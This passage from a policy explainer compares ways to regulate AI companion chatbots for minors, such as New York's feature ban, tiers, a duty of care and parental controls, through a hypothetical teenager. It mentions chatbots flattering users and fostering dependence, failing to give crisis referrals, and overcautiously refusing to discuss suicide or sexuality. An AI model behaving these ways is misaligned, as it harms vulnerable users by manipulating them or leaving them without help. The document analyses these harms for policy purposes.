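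The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on unsafe AI companion features for minors* (2026), still uses the word "companion" but removes most of its meaning. A "covered AI companion" is any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. That includes Dana's assistant, whether or not it simulates a relationship. The law then lists twelve unsafe kinds of feature that companies may not provide to minors. They include features that:

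- suggest that the chatbot is human, alive or feels emotions, or has a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- express personal opinions or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- ask about the user's emotions without being asked to;
- use personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before;
- encourage secrecy, isolation or self-harm.

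A company can offer these features to adults only after checking their age by a method that doesn't rely on their word. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the company to destroy unlawfully collected data and algorithms trained on it.

Several of these rules target the kind of behaviour that increased attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The evidence for the memory rule is weaker, because giving the model access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

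The most serious objection is that such a list also covers useful, harmless behaviour. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written by a New York employers' group against an earlier draft, gives the example of a tutor that tells a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer." The legislature dealt with some of the group's complaints. The original bill, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on unsafe chatbot features for minors* (2026), would have banned chatbots from calling themselves "I", let injured people sue and presumed that a chatbot which encouraged self-harm had contributed to it. The legislature removed these provisions but kept the ban on personal opinions. It also tightened the rule on flattery, which had originally applied only when flattery took priority over the user's safety.

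If the law had applied to Dana, the company would have had to check her age or switch off the listed features for everyone. Her assistant could still have responded to what she said about her parents that evening. But it couldn't have brought the subject up the next day, told her it cared about her or asked, unprompted, how she was feeling, so she might never have become attached to it.

However, this law wouldn't have required a crisis referral on the night she wrote that she would rather not be alive. It bans promoting suicide, which a sympathetic reply doesn't do. New York's older companion law does require referrals, but its narrower definition probably excludes her assistant. The memory rule could even make her less safe because it has no exception for safety, unlike the memory limit in the EU's proposed KIDS Act. The attorney general can write regulations under the law and should try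 to use them to fix this problem, although a fix by the legislature would be more secure.

### Tiers based on risk or role

A tiered law would impose light duties on most chatbots and heavier duties on riskier ones. Australia already uses tiers for harmful content, and Rauh and colleagues want the EU to classify services likely to form relationships with users as high-risk. In July 2026, US Senators Jon Husted and Andy Kim introduced the CHAT Act 2.0, which divides chatbots into tiers. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) praises the bill for separating companions from general-purpose assistants, which Husted's first bill failed to do.

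The top tier could be very demanding. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) calls companion bots a public health problem and argues that regulators can no longer justify treating such technology differently from drugs and medical devices, which makers must prove safe before selling. Requiring that proof for every chatbot would be a heavy burden, but it might be reasonable for a small group of products aimed at lonely teenagers.

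Tiers are attractive because a spelling tutor and a virtual boyfriend don't need the same supervision. But a chatbot's role can change after the company has classified it, as happened with Dana's assistant. A regulator would probably have put the assistant in a low tier, where the company might only have had to disclose that it was AI. Agarwal and colleagues' findings about coaches also suggest that the obvious ranking, with romance at the top and self-improvement near the bottom, could be wrong.

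A better version would require companies to regularly review an assistant's tier based on how people use it. If a company found from its records that thousands of teenagers were talking to the assistant late at night about their families, it would have to move the assistant up a tier and add a crisis protocol and limits on emotional behaviour. Such a review might have helped Dana if it had taken place in November. Reviewing each account separately would be faster, but it would raise the same surveillance problem as China's draft rules.

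### A general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues propose a general, open-ended duty of care, rather than fixed lists and tiers, for the companies behind companion chatbots, because these companies have gained a new kind of power over their users' emotional lives. A law that names particular risks will miss others, and a company can complete every required assessment while its product keeps making people dependent.

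Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) makes a more specific proposal, under which Congress would require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their chatbots for child safety and publish the results. The group points out that no federal law requires such tests and that companies can withdraw voluntary commitments. It also cites Common Sense Media, which rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026 because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

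Negligence law already requires reasonable care, but a statutory duty would settle in advance that the company owes that care to the user, which OpenAI has disputed in the Florida State University case. It could also require tests before anyone is hurt, while a negligence suit normally begins after an injury.

Ambrose, writing for ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects that such duties are so vague that companies wouldn't know what they had to do. Ambrose warns that lawyers would bring expensive and frivolous suits, and that cautious companies would stop their chatbots from discussing suicide, eating disorders or sexuality at all. The last danger is the most worrying. If Dana's assistant had refused to discuss the subject, its maker might have felt safer from lawsuits, but Dana would have been worse off than with the sympathetic reply.

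The proposal for published tests partly addresses this objection. A regulator could specify what companies must test and count a refusal to engage as a failure. The November 2026 study shows that such a test is possible, and because models differ widely, a court could compare a company's chatbot with others.

Under this duty, the maker of Dana's assistant would have had to ask before release how teenagers were likely to use it. OpenAI's figures would have made both suicidal messages and emotional attachment foreseeable. The maker would probably have had to test long conversations as well as single messages, fix the failures it found and give Dana a crisis referral that night. It's less clear whether reasonable care would have required the maker to do anything in October, when she was only talking about her parents. A judge might not decide that question until years later.

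### Narrow safeguards and parental controls

Ambrose would rather give parents better tools and write rules only for documented harms. Parents could set a "child flag" on a device, which would identify the user as a minor to apps and websites without requiring everyone else to prove their age. Companies would offer parental controls, such as time limits, content filters and restrictions on flattering language. Ambrose also supports crisis referrals when children express suicidal thoughts, standards for chatbots that provide professional services, and exemptions for low-risk tools such as shopping assistants. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, mandatory time limits and bans on minors.

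This approach has a constitutional advantage because, according to the Cato Institute's *Internet safety*, courts in earlier cases about children's online safety treated parental controls as a less restrictive alternative to regulation. It also allows for differences between families, and for the fact that a chatbot may be the only help available at midnight to a teenager who can't see a therapist.

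Its main weakness is that it depends on parents knowing about the problem and having time to deal with it. Sewell Setzer's mother says she did not know. Dana's parents are separating, and they think she is using the assistant for chemistry. If they never set the flag, the company might not know that she is a child. Common Sense Media's *Protecting kids in the AI era* argues that technology is more powerful and persuasive than the idea of personal responsibility, so the whole industry needs binding rules.

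In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht is sceptical of narrow solutions for different reasons. Labelling a chatbot as made for children may reassure parents so much that they stop checking it, and nobody knows what kind of chatbot companies would train for children.

Even so, Ambrose's proposal would have done more for Dana on her worst night than New York's stricter new law. Its duty to refer suicidal children to a crisis service would apply to general-purpose assistants, so she would have received a phone number if the company had known or assumed she was a minor. The proposal would have done little for her in the three months before that unless her parents had set limits.

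### Dana's assistant under each approach

| Approach | Before she started using it | While she was coming to confide in it | After she wrote that she would rather not be alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's feature rules | Check her age or switch off the listed features | No use of personal details from earlier sessions; no flattery or expressions of feeling | No referral required by this law |
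| Tiers | Classify the assistant, probably as low-risk | Little, unless a review moved it to a higher tier | Depends on the tier |
| Duty of care | Assess how teenagers would use it; test long conversations | Uncertain | Probably a crisis referral |
| Narrow safeguards | Offer parental controls; recognise a child flag | Whatever limits her parents had set | A crisis referral, if the company treated her as a minor |

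Legislators can adopt more than one of these proposals. The simplest improvement would be to require crisis referrals from every chatbot that can discuss personal matters, whatever its maker calls it. This would cost companies little, wouldn't require them to identify children, and would give Dana the same protection as Luis, whose role-play app California already covers. It wouldn't prevent users from becoming attached to chatbots, and it would miss those who never say explicitly that they are in crisis.

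For those problems, the evidence favours a few rules about relationship-seeking behaviour, combined with a duty to test how a chatbot responds over long conversations. The rules should be narrower than New York's, so that a chatbot tutor can praise a correct answer and a chatbot assistant can remember that a pupil was suicidal yesterday.

Age would still limit most of these protections. If Dana were 19, New York's feature rules, the duty proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation and most of Ambrose's safeguards would no longer apply to her. Fraser and colleagues' duty would still apply if a court accepted that a homework assistant had become a companion.
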